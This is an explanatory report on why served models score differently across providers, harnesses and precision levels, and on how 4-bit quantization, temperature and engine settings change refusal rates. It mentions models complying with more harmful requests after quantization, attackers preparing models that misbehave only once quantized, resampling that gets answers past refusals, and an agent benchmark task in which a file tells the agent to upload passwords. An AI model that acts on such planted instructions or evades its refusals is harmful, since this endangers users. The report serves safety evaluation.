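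Rejected requests are the hardest failures to attribute to either the provider or the test. A benchmark sends hundreds of questions in a short time and can hit a limit that a single user would never reach, so some rejections result from how the test was run. But a company that sends thousands of requests an hour would hit the same limit. Epoch AI defends counting errors as failures when comparing providers, but for its public table of model scores it normally makes sure no errors remain before reporting a result. The same endpoint could therefore score badly in the provider comparison and well in the public table, with both scores correct.

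The comparison probably understates the problem with output limits, because Epoch AI excluded providers whose limits were too low for a model instead of giving them a low score. It may overstate the problem for older models. Providers were noticeably worse at serving GLM-4.6 than the older Qwen3, which fits a pattern of bugs that appear with a new release and get fixed later. Evaluators are most eager to publish scores soon after a release, before those bugs are fixed. OpenRouter paid for the requests that went through its platform, and Epoch AI says it kept editorial control.

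Artificial Analysis had seen both the bugs and the fixes in August 2025, soon after OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b. It ran the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a maths competition, 32 times on each provider at high reasoning effort. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) recorded the results in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*. Six providers had a median score of 93.3 per cent, or 28 problems. Parasail's median was 90.0, Groq's 86.7, Amazon's 83.3 and Azure's 80.0. CompactifAI, whose owner sells compressed models that it says keep their original accuracy, had a median of 36.7.

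According to a Microsoft employee, Azure's score came from an old version of vLLM that ignored the effort setting, so every request got medium effort. Microsoft fixed it, and by 20 August Azure and Groq had both reached 93.3 per cent. Amazon was at 80.0 per cent, one problem lower than before, and CompactifAI was no longer on the chart. Azure's result is one of the few cases where someone at the provider confirmed the cause, which was unrelated to the weights or their precision. Knowing that Azure served the model at full precision would not have let a customer predict the score.

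A year later, Artificial Analysis began to publish its Endpoint Accuracy Index, which gives equal weight to tool calling (500 questions), scientific reasoning (250 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions) and recall from long documents (25 questions). Each result is a percentage of what the company's own reference deployment scores. The causes were familiar:

- With GLM-5.2, low output limits cut answers off before the model had finished its reasoning. The endpoints with the lowest limits scored half the reference result or less on the science questions.
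- With gpt-oss-120b, some endpoints scored 22 per cent on tool calling, against 37 for the reference, because providers read and format tool calls differently. Some also wrote far less reasoning at the same effort setting.
- With DeepSeek V4 Pro, most endpoints matched the reference, and DeepSeek's own scored slightly above it.

On the first two models, the lowest-scoring endpoints generated about half as many tokens as the reference. Answer length is therefore a warning sign that customers can easily check, because they can count tokens without knowing the correct answers.

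The index averages three parts, which can hide a fault in one of them. An endpoint that scores 22 on tool calling against the reference's 37 gets 59 per cent for that part, but 86 per cent overall if it matches the reference on the other two. The 59 matters much more to someone building an agent, a program in which the model calls tools to carry out a task. Artificial Analysis also chose questions that separate endpoints well, so the gaps are probably wider than they would be on a random sample of customers' requests. The index counts an endpoint as being at parity when its result falls within the reference's 95 per cent confidence interval. This is weaker than an equivalence test, because it shows only that nobody has detected a difference.

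Price is a poor guide to how well an endpoint scores. Artificial Analysis now lists 15 providers for gpt-oss-120b, and the cost of a typical benchmark task varies among them by a factor of up to 10.5. Some of that variation may reflect efficient hardware. But cutting reasoning short also lowers an endpoint's score and makes it look cheaper per task, because it writes fewer tokens.

Li and colleagues studied hosted models using logs from the last quarter of 2025 from AI Ping, a Chinese routing service that several of them work for. Listed prices for popular models were mostly close to the developer's own, while speed, context length and error handling varied widely. Some providers were too slow on fewer than 0.3 per cent of requests and others on nearly 5 per cent, though the study doesn't disclose what counted as slow. The researchers didn't measure whether answers were right, so they can't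 show that one provider's version of a model is more capable than another's.

A shorter context window lowers scores only on tasks that no longer fit in it. A provider that halves the window may score the same on short questions but be unable to process the whole of a contract that exceeds the new limit. A benchmark made of short questions, such as GPQA, will not detect the change.

Their findings on errors also help to explain scores like those in Epoch AI's comparison. Some providers reported success but sent an empty answer, or an error message in place of the answer. Evaluation software that retries failed requests won't retry these, because they were reported as successes. It will pass the empty text to the marking program, which will mark it wrong. The error then lowers the model's accuracy score, and a reader can't tell it apart from a question the model couldn't answer.

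Li and colleagues also calculated that sending about 1.5 million requests for Qwen3-32B to cheaper providers would have cut the bill by 37.8 per cent compared with official prices. They note that this doesn't show the answers would have been equally good, which is a large caveat given what Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis found.

### What the scaffold lets the model remember

When a model works on a task over many steps, rather than answering a single question, its score also depends heavily on the scaffold. Epoch AI compared scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models fix real bugs in software projects. Changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Scores across the two models and three scaffolds ranged from about 55 to 72 per cent, according to The Decoder. The scaffold's effect is generally larger for weaker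 models.

The type of API can also affect scores, since it determines what information passes from one step to the next. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI reported gains of up to 3 per cent on SWE-bench Verified from its newer Responses API over the standard Chat Completions format. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a difference of 23 points between its own API and the standard one on tau-bench, which simulates customer service conversations. Both figures come from the developers themselves, who would like customers to use their own APIs.

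Scores moved much more on ARC-AGI-3, and an independent organization confirmed the difference. The ARC Prize Foundation built this benchmark from unfamiliar two-dimensional games that come without instructions. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with human players, so finishing a game isn't enough for full marks.

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes this to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after each action. The model could still see its past moves and some short notes, but it had to work out the game again every turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began to drop the oldest messages, so the model lost its earliest moves too.

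OpenAI's engineers kept the model's reasoning from one action to the next and, instead of dropping old messages, summarized the history when it got too long, which is called compaction. With these two changes, the score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48 per cent. The engineers argue that a benchmark should use these settings because ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, use them too.

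OpenAI was defending its own product against a low score, and might have chosen settings that favored the product. But in September, ARC Prize tested the next model, GPT-6 Astra, on its semi-private games and ran two harnesses itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and the cost of each run. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction.

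| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard (rounded) | Cost, Provider Adapter (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

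The two harnesses' best scores, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, come from different effort settings. At the same setting, the gap ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to 80 at low effort. The Provider Adapter was also cheaper in every row. For the games the model solved with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter used 49 per cent fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time.

The effort setting hardly affected Astra's score with the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7 per cent there with no reasoning effort, 34 points more than at maximum effort with the Standard harness. With the Standard harness, effort affected the score a great deal, but the model did better with no effort than with low effort. An evaluator who had tested only one harness would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how effort affects scores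 with the other.

ARC Prize treats neither score as the true one. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface so that the models can be compared. The Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. Using Astra in ChatGPT is closer to the Provider Adapter setup. A developer whose simple program starts each request afresh and discards the earlier reasoning is closer to the Standard setup, and may never find out how much better the model could do.

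### Whose difference is it?

A gap between two scores can be due to the model, the service or the tester, and who is responsible for the same fault can vary from case to case. If a company runs its product on Ollama without changing the default repetition penalty, the fault is the service's, because its customers get the worse answers. The tester is at fault when a researcher evaluates a model on Ollama and publishes the low score as a fact about the model.

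Some errors come only from the test setup. IQuest-Coder, a model with 40 billion weights, beat much larger models on SWE-bench because of a mistake in the test environment. The Decoder reports that the environment contained each project's full history, including the later changes that fixed the bugs, and the model read the solutions there. Users would not get that performance on bugs that nobody has fixed yet.

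Epoch AI compared the GPQA scores that developers had published for their best models between 2023 and 2025 with its own runs, and most matched closely. This makes it less likely that developers commonly inflate their scores. It also helps explain discrepancies elsewhere. If two evaluators using different software get the same score from a properly configured model, and a third gets half that score from a cheap endpoint, the endpoint is the most likely cause. But the comparison covers only a multiple-choice test, where the scaffold has little effect. It is also weak evidence about what ordinary users get, since they may not have the evaluators' settings.

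The effect of a configuration change also depends on the model. Across the same six implementations, the DeepSeek model's GSM8K score moved by 16.60 points and Qwen3 Thinking 30B's by 0.38. Part of that difference is luck, since the Qwen template happened not to use the marker that Ollama and LMDeploy duplicated, though customers benefit from the stability either way. As with scaffolds, a figure measured on one model doesn't carry over to another.

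The same problem makes it hard to divide a gap neatly between model and harness. TNW reports that many people compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8, a mistake it admits making in its own launch coverage. The first score came from the Provider Adapter and the second from the Standard harness. Astra leads Sol by 54.9 points with the Standard harness, and the Provider Adapter adds the other 37.2 points of the 92.1-point gap. Even this breakdown may not show how much of the improvement is due to the model.

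But how much of the gain comes from each change depends on which comes first. Suppose Sol would have scored 38 per cent on the semi-private games with its reasoning retained, about what OpenAI measured on the public ones. Then changing the harness first adds 30 points, and changing the model adds another 62. The two calculations differ because the harness helps one model more than the other, so the combined gain has no single correct division. Comparing the two models requires the same harness for both, and forecasting what users will get requires the harness they will use.

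## Refusals when the model runs at lower precision

*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) reports that people who convert a model from 16 bits per weight to four usually check how capable the copy is without checking its refusals. Yet chat models on phones and laptops are usually four-bit copies, which a third party often makes with a single command. Measurements of refusals in four-bit copies vary widely, from a refusal rate 68 points lower than the original's to a model that became 10 points less willing to go along with harmful requests.

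### How rounding works

To quantize a model, a program divides the weights into small groups, often of 32 or 64, and gives each group a scale. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.70. A simple four-bit scheme uses 15 of the 16 possible values, the whole numbers from −7 to 7. One step on this grid is then 0.70 / 7 = 0.1. The file stores a weight of 0.34 as the number 3, and the engine reads it back as 0.30, an error of −0.04. With fewer bits the grid gets coarser:

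| Bits | Steps between zero and 0.70 | Size of a step | 0.34 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 127 | 0.0055 | 0.342 |
| 4 | 7 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |

Jokar (2026) explains in *Transforms for LLM Quantization* that one unusually large weight can make rounding less accurate for the rest of its group, because the largest weight sets the step for the whole group. If the largest weight were 2.80 instead of 0.70, the step would be 0.4, so 0.34 would become 0.40 and 0.15 would become zero. With smaller groups, a large weight affects fewer others, but the files take more space because each group stores its own scale. Kaya's four-bit files use 4.5 bits per weight with groups of 64 and 5 bits with groups of 32.

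### What each format tries to preserve

GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, comes in quantization levels such as Q8_0, Q5_K_M and Q2_K. The number in each name is roughly the bits per weight. In the middle levels, the last letter shows how many of the more sensitive weights the file keeps at higher precision (M for medium, S for small). The basic aim of quantization is to keep every weight close to its original value.

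AWQ (activation-aware weight quantization) runs sample text through the model to find the weights that multiply large inputs, and gives those weights priority. Suppose 0.34 is one of them. AWQ might double it to 0.68 and halve the input to compensate. Rounding to the grid then gives 0.70, which is equivalent to 0.35 on the original scale, so the error shrinks from 0.04 to 0.01.

To keep each layer's output the same on sample text, GPTQ rounds the weights in turn and adjusts those it hasn't reached yet to cancel the error so far. For example, suppose two weights are 0.34 and 0.24, and their inputs are usually about equal, so that only their sum of 0.58 matters. Rounding each to the nearest 0.1 gives 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50. GPTQ rounds the first to 0.30, adds the missing 0.04 to the second, and rounds the resulting 0.28 to 0.30. The sum is then 0.60, much closer to 0.58.

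None of these methods is designed to preserve refusals. The sample text is typically ordinary writing, and a method can reproduce the model's behaviour on it without preserving the weights that matter mainly when a request is harmful. Refusals may also be easy to disturb. Kaya cites earlier work showing that a refusal depends heavily on the first few tokens of the reply, and that the refusals that were weakest at full precision are the ones that break after quantization. If "I can't" is only slightly more likely than "Sure" as an opening, a small error can make "Sure" more likely without making the model noticeably worse at anything else.

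### Copies that kept their quality but refused less

In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026), the independent researcher Kadadekar directly tested whether good quality scores can stand in for a safety test, using 51 combinations of model and format. The six models had between 1 and 7 billion weights and came from the Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families. The combinations included seven GGUF levels, one of them unquantized, and 11 four-bit files made with AWQ or GPTQ. Each combination got about 735 prompts for quality, such as summaries and programming tasks, and 468 for safety. Kadadekar compared each one with the same model at 16 bits or, if that wasn't available, at the highest precision that was.

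A combination counted as a "hidden danger" if its refusal rate fell by at least ten points from the baseline while its quality improved or fell by no more than two points. Nine combinations met this rule, and a tenth nearly did. The quality column below shows BERTScore, which compares the meaning of a text with that of a reference answer.

| Model | Format | Change in quality | Change in refusal rate |
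|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S | +0.98 | −13.64 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Q2_K | +2.39 | −12.27 |
| Mistral 7B (near miss) | Q2_K | −2.12 | −11.36 |

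Seven of the nine are among the 11 AWQ and GPTQ files. Two more of those 11, both made from Qwen2.5 1.5B, lost quality as well as refusals, so a quality check would have caught them. The GGUF files did much better. At Q8_0, Q6_K, Q5_K_M and Q4_K_M, no model's refusal rate changed by more than 2.73 points according to the main judge, a language model. The largest change was 8.18 points at Q3_K_S and 16.36 at Q2_K. Kadadekar still rejected one of the six Q4_K_M files after further checks, and considers Q5_K_M the lowest level that looks acceptable, subject to review.

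The study has several weak points. It covers no model above 7 billion weights, and Kadadekar warns against applying it to models of 13 billion or more. Language models did all the judging. Gemma 3 12B was the main judge. Claude Sonnet 4 relabelled 11,470 answers and agreed with it on 89.9 per cent, and the new labels left all ten rows in the same category. This makes an error by one judge less likely, but two language models can make the same mistake. The study also counted refusals by searching for typical phrases, and for one Mistral file this count differed from the judge's by 65 points. At least one row depends on which count is used. The table gives the Q3_K_S file a fall of 13.64 points, but the judge found no change above 8.18 points at that level.

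The changes in the table are all multiples of 1/220, so the refusal rates appear to be based on 220 prompts. A fall of 12.27 points would then mean the model refused 27 fewer prompts, and a fall of 68.18 points would mean it refused 150 fewer. The largest falls are too big to be due to chance.

The software might explain part of the changes in refusals. Kadadekar ran the GGUF files in llama.cpp through Ollama, the AWQ files in AutoAWQ and the GPTQ files in AutoGPTQ, so the format and the software changed together. Pape and colleagues had found that Ollama's defaults alone could lower a model's score by many points. Rounding also shouldn't make a model write better, yet the quality scores of two copies of Llama 3.2 1B rose by more than eight points. Something else, perhaps the way the software assembled the prompt, may have changed along with the weights.

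*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also found that AWQ weakened refusals. It tested Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 7B Instruct and reported the failure rate, the share of harmful requests that a model went along with. The rate was 0.3 per cent for the original Llama and 42.4 per cent for its four-bit copy, but under different sampling settings. At the settings that produced the 42.4 per cent, the original failed on 25.1 per cent. Across the six settings with figures for both versions, the four-bit Llama failed 4.5 to 17.3 percentage points more often than the original, and the four-bit Gemma 5.7 to 7.5 points more. Quality barely changed, with Llama's score on MT-Bench, which rates conversations out of 10, falling from 6.65 to 6.51.

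Chen and colleagues' eight-bit results are harder to explain. The eight-bit Llama failed 3.4 to 15.9 points more often than the original, and nearly as often as the four-bit copy, although the eight-bit grid in the example above is 18 times finer. If rounding caused the extra failures, the much smaller errors at eight bits should have caused far fewer. This again suggests some other difference between the two set-ups. But when they kept the weights most important for refusals at 16 bits and rounded the rest to four, Llama's failure rate returned to 25.0 per cent, as one would expect if rounding those weights had caused the failures.

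They also tested three methods that train the model on a few examples as part of quantization. With ten harmless examples, the four-bit Llama's failure rate was between 16.9 and 42.3 per cent, depending on the method. With ten openly harmful ones, it was between 71.2 and 85.3 per cent. But they point out that even light training can weaken an unquantized model's refusals. With the harmless examples, each method's eight-bit and four-bit failure rates were within two percentage points of each other, so the training probably raised the failure rate more than the rounding did.

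The paper mainly proposes a method for repairing the quantized model. It trains the model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one from the original and one from the quantized copy, to prefer the original's answer, and updates only the weights that matter most for safety. In one test, this cut a four-bit Llama's failure rate from 42.2 to 1.8 per cent in 1.2 hours of GPU time. A four-bit model can therefore keep most of its refusals if someone trains it to.

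### The same model, with different results

Other studies have tested the two Llama models that did worst in Kadadekar's table and found little or no loss. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) ran eight models with fewer than 2 billion weights in NF4, another four-bit format, on 520 harmful instructions. Kaya tested Llama 3.2 3B in several four-bit versions on 400 jailbreak prompts. Positive numbers in the table mean the quantized copy complied with more harmful requests than the original.

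| Model | Four-bit version | Study | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | Kadadekar | +68.2 |
| | AWQ | Kadadekar | +61.8 |
| | NF4 | Abbas and colleagues | +0.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | Kadadekar | +22.7 |
| | GPTQ | Kadadekar | +20.9 |
| | Q4_K_M | Kaya | +2.5 (not significant) |
| | AWQ | Kaya | +1.0 (not significant) |
| | GPTQ | Kaya | −5.2 |
| | Default format of the MLX engine | Kaya | −10.3 |

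The studies used different prompts, and Kadadekar and Abbas and colleagues counted refusals, while Kaya counted replies that did what the prompt asked. The numbers are therefore not strictly comparable, but a 60-point difference is too large to dismiss for that reason. At the very least, neither "four-bit" nor "four-bit AWQ" is a sufficient description of a model.

Kaya offers an explanation. A four-bit copy is the original model plus a particular pattern of errors. Kaya built artificial copies of two models to test whether the effect on refusals depends on that exact pattern or whether any pattern of the same size would have the same effect. In the running example, the weight 0.34 becomes 0.30 in the real copy, 0.38 in a mirror-image copy (where every error has the opposite sign), and 0.32 in a copy with errors half the size. In other copies, Kaya shuffled the errors within each group or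 replaced them with random noise of the same size.

The six random copies of each model changed compliance by an average of 0.4 and −1.1 points, neither distinguishable from zero, though individual copies of Llama 3.2 3B ranged from −7.3 to +6.5 points. The real errors had a clear effect, which grew roughly in proportion to their size. Their mirror image had the opposite effect, though not significantly by itself. So the change depended on the exact pattern of errors, and another program that rounds the same weights differently can produce a copy that behaves differently. This would explain how careful studies of the same model can disagree.

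The direction of the change also varied. Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45.0 per cent of the jailbreak prompts at 16 bits and 34.8 per cent in the four-bit MLX version. The four-bit version also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests written in the same style, so the drop doesn't show that it judged harm better. Qwen2.5 3B showed no significant change on these prompts, but in a test that supplied the opening words of a compliant reply, its four-bit copy produced harmful content in 24.2 per cent of cases, against 18.0 per cent for the original. Qwen3 4B showed no significant change in either test.

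Kaya tested only three small models, always took the top token, cut replies off at 128 tokens, and was the only human labeller. But the tests had a plan written in advance and used the same prompts for every version, which makes them better evidence about rounding than a comparison that also changes the software.

Judging introduces errors of its own. Abbas and colleagues found with a phrase search that the four-bit copies failed to refuse 4.7 points more often, but after calibration against human labels, the measured increase in harmful compliance was only 2.6 points. A very small model can fail to refuse a request without giving a useful answer. Their first phrase search also missed every refusal from one model family because those models wrote "can't" with a curly apostrophe. Kaya's judge erred in the other direction, estimating an increase of 6.2 points for Qwen2.5 3B, while the human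 labels gave 19.4, with a wide uncertainty range of 6.0 to 33.4.

*Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) compared three quantized versions of Qwen3 4B with the original on 300 prompts per test. The model fulfilled 14.67 per cent of unsafe requests at 16 bits, 13.33 at eight bits, 11.00 with AWQ and 19.00 with a plainer four-bit method. The increase with the plainer method amounts to 13 prompts, which is within the range of chance for a test of this size. On a test of deceptive requests, compliance rose from 42.67 to 53.67 per cent with the same method. Chance is a less likely explanation for that 11-point increase, but it was the largest of a dozen comparisons, and the researchers didn't repeat the runs or calculate confidence intervals.

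### Larger models

Most of this evidence comes from models small enough to run on a laptop. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) tested models with up to 8 billion weights and had five linguists rate answers to 1,067 risky questions. The original Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to 7.36 per cent of the questions, compared with 7.77 per cent for a four-bit version made with QUIK, which leaves the most influential weights unrounded. A two-bit version made with another method gave unsafe answers to 13.45 per cent, and another 6.28 per cent of its answers were gibberish or repetition.

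The best quantization method depended on the model. When a language model rated the answers, QUIK was the safest four-bit method for Llama but the least safe for Mistral 7B, whose share of safe answers fell from 84.82 to 76.38 per cent. AWQ lowered Mistral's share by less than two percentage points.

Earlier researchers had quantized models of around 70 billion weights, but according to a survey by Kharinaev and colleagues, they tested them only with multiple-choice questions. Such questions measure whether a model can recognize a safe answer, not whether it refuses a harmful request. Kharinaev and colleagues demonstrated the difference with a copy of Llama whose refusals had been deliberately removed. It scored 73.90 on a multiple-choice safety test, the same as the normal model, but the linguists rated 37.03 per cent of its answers unsafe. Good multiple-choice results at 70 billion weights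 are therefore weak evidence about refusals.

*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) measured refusals in larger models, but rounded the cache of earlier calculations instead of the weights. With a four-bit cache, the refusal rate on 320 harmful requests rose from 37.5 to 38.4 per cent for Mixtral 8x7B and from 63.4 to 67.8 per cent for a model with 24 billion weights. With a two-bit cache, the rates fell to 6.6 and 50.0 per cent respectively. Mixtral's small increase at four bits was the net result of larger changes in both directions. It complied with 19 requests it had previously refused (15.8 per cent of those refused), so it must have refused about 22 it had previously complied with.

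There are reasons to expect lower precision to weaken refusals less in larger models, but few studies have measured this directly. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) cites research in which large models behaved more consistently than small ones across quantization methods. Jokar notes that the large open-weight models released in four bits in 2025 and 2026 keep sensitive parts at higher precision, and that some were trained with the rounding in place. A developer that releases a four-bit file can run its refusal tests on the same file that providers will load. If a provider rounds that file further, or makes its own four-bit copy of a 16-bit release, the developer's tests do not cover the result.

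### Does good quality show that refusals are intact?

A provider that approves a converted model on benchmark scores alone assumes that a model that keeps its quality also keeps its safety. Kadadekar tested this by pairing each quality measure with each safety measure and checking, for each of six models, whether the two rose and fell together across formats. In all 36 pairings, they did for some models but not for others. Chance alone would split nearly every pairing this way, since six coin tosses all agree only two times in 64. The result therefore doesn't show that higher quality makes a model less safe, but a quality measure that tracks safety no better than a coin toss is no use as a safety check.

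Software may explain the Llama 2 and Llama 3.2 cases, where quality held and refusals fell. Kaya's artificial copies avoid this problem because only the weights changed. The copy of Llama 3.2 3B with half-size errors was already 5.8 points less compliant, but the probability it gave to the original's own answers had hardly changed, so a standard quality check would probably have missed the shift. A poor result on a quality check also doesn't always mean that refusals have changed. Of the formats Kaya tested on Qwen2.5 3B, MXFP4 reproduced the original's ordinary answers worst but left its refusals unchanged.

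A bad quality score is still a useful warning. When Agnihotri and colleagues quantized Qwen3 1.7B to four bits with the plain method, its programming score fell from 41.46 to 9.15 per cent, and 42 per cent of its answers to unsafe requests were incoherent. The judge also recorded a 20.89-point rise in fulfilled requests, though some of those answers may have been incoherent too. A provider would be unlikely to deploy that copy after seeing its quality scores. But a model can score well on quality and still have become less safe, and a provider is most likely to skip the safety test when the quality scores are good.

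Eight-bit quantization is probably safer than four-bit for a provider with enough memory. Kadadekar found changes of at most 2.60 points at Q8_0, and none of Kaya's eight-bit copies differed significantly from the original after correction for multiple tests. Chen and colleagues' Llama 2 is the main exception. At four bits, Kadadekar and Kaya both measured little change with Q4_K_M, but Kaya found nothing that predicts which files will shift. Attackers can also prepare a model that behaves well until someone quantizes it. The remaining option is to test each quantized file against its original on harmful requests.

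To reduce that work, Kadadekar proposes a screen based on how a model's refusals begin. Files that lost refusals also tended to lose the stock phrases that open them. The screen flagged all ten rows in the table above and cleared 23 of the 45 quantized files. However, Kadadekar tuned it on those same files and says it would need recalibrating elsewhere.

In the full comparison, as with maths scores, individual results can change while the overall rate stays about the same. At eight bits, 7 to 35 per cent of Kaya's replies matched the original token for token, and the judge's verdict changed on 3 to 10 per cent of prompts, but the overall rates stayed within 1.2 points.

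## Refusals when sampling, batching or the engine changes

Quantization changes a model's weights, but refusals can also change when the weights stay the same and only the settings around them differ. Sometimes the difference is due to chance. A model may refuse a harmful request on some attempts and answer it on others, so a tester who asks only once might see a refusal and miss the answers that more attempts would reveal. But a setting can also change the probability of refusal, and then repeating the test in the reference configuration, however many times, will not show how the served configuration behaves.

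### Temperature and repeated attempts

At temperature 0, a model that favours refusing even slightly will refuse every time, apart from the effects of rounding. At higher temperatures it will sometimes answer. Suppose, for simplicity, that a reply to some harmful request can begin only with a refusal or an answer, that the opening settles the rest, and that an answer has a 5 per cent chance at temperature 1. The sampling formula then gives the chance of an answer at other temperatures. If each attempt independently has a chance p of producing an answer, the chance of at least one answer in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For ten attempts at temperature 1, that is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent.

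| Temperature | Chance of an answer on one attempt | Chance of at least one answer in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 1.5% | 14% |
| 1 | 5% | 40% |
| 2 | 19% | 87% |

A tester who sends this request once at temperature 1 will record a refusal 19 times out of 20.

Larsen measured how often real models vary like this in *The Instability of Safety* (2026). He gave 876 harmful requests from two standard test sets to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion weights, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled the 70,080 answers as refusals, partial answers or compliance. The table gives the flip rate, the share of requests whose five answers at a given temperature did not all get the same label.

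| Temperature | Average | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8% | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 13.9% | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 16.8% | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 19.4% | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

Many of these flips are mild, between a partial answer and a refusal. Over all 20 answers per request, 24.9 per cent of requests flipped when answers were sorted into three labels, but only 11.4 per cent did when partial answers counted as refusals. Requests about copyrighted text were by far the least stable, while none of the 15 about self-harm fell below Larsen's threshold for stability.

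The 7.8 per cent at temperature 0 can't come from the random seed, which has no effect there. Part of it comes from rounding, since Larsen ran requests in batches of 32 on vLLM with its ordinary kernels. Llama's five answers were identical for 73.4 per cent of requests, and Qwen2.5's for only 17.6 per cent. Another part comes from the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which gave inconsistent labels on nine of the 154 requests where Qwen2.5's five answers were identical. As a rough estimate, if the judge was equally inconsistent on the rest, it would account for about 51 of that model's 81 flips at temperature 0. For Llama, the judge was inconsistent on only one of the 643 requests with identical answers.

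Larsen also checked how well a single answer predicts the majority label of all five, using Llama 3.1 8B and a different judge. The single answer matched the majority label for 98.7 per cent of requests at temperature 0 and 90.3 per cent at temperature 1. With three answers, agreement at temperature 1 rose to 94.8 per cent. These figures are slightly inflated, because the single answer is itself one of the five. The majority label is also an odd target for a safety test, because a request that the model refuses four times out of five is labelled "refusal" even though one user in five gets something else.

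In this study, a higher temperature made individual verdicts less predictable but did not raise average compliance. The share of fully compliant answers was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0 per cent. Larsen suggests that some answers at that temperature were too incoherent to count as help.

Refusals weaken at higher temperatures. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) took the prompts that seven models refuse at temperature 0 and sampled ten answers to each at higher temperatures, using sampling rules that drop the least likely tokens to keep the text readable. At temperature 2, an average of 91.9 per cent of the sampled answers were still coherent refusals, with a range from 84.0 to 97.9 per cent. Depending on the model, between 14.5 and 38.2 per cent of the refused prompts got at least one coherent answer that wasn't a refusal. Not all of these are failures, because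 about half the prompts in the full test set were harmless and a model should answer them. Temperature 2 is also far above what most services use.

Howard and colleagues propose a way for providers to preserve a model's temperature-0 refusals at any temperature. The engine first generates a few tokens at temperature 0. If they begin like one of the model's usual refusals, the engine completes the refusal. Otherwise it discards the tokens and samples normally. At temperature 2, this kept 98.3 per cent of refusals and added 2.2 to 4.3 per cent to the typical waiting time for other requests. A provider using this method could rely more on a refusal test run at temperature 0, though only for requests the model refuses at that setting.

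### Settings that nobody sent

A tester can control for temperature only if they know its value. *V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 212 tasks that each contain a danger, such as a file that tells the agent to upload passwords, and used programs to check whether the harm happened. It combined 11 models with five harnesses. Four of the harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex, sent no temperature, so the server used its own default. Only Mini-SWE-agent, a very simple harness, passed on the values the researchers had chosen.

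| Model | Temperature with Mini-SWE-agent | Temperature with the other four harnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.6 | 1.0, the engine's default |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.6 | 0.6, the default for this model |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.6 | 1.0, the default for this model |
| Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 | 0 | Whatever the provider's default is |

In the illustration above, lowering the default temperature from 1.0 to 0.6 would cut the chance of an answer from 5 per cent to 0.7 per cent. Feng and colleagues' results don't show such an effect. With Qwen3.8-27B, 47.8 per cent of tasks led to harm with Mini-SWE-agent at temperature 0.6, compared with 42.8 to 51.9 per cent with the other harnesses at 1.0. But the harnesses also differ in prompts and tools, which could hide an effect of temperature.

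Codex requested medium reasoning effort for GPT-5.5 and low effort for GPT-5.6 Sol, so a comparison of the two models in Codex also compares two effort settings. When the researchers turned on adaptive thinking for Claude Opus 4.8 in Mini-SWE-agent, the share of runs that caused harm fell from 27 to 23 per cent. The temperature changed at the same time, and they say they can't tell which change was responsible.

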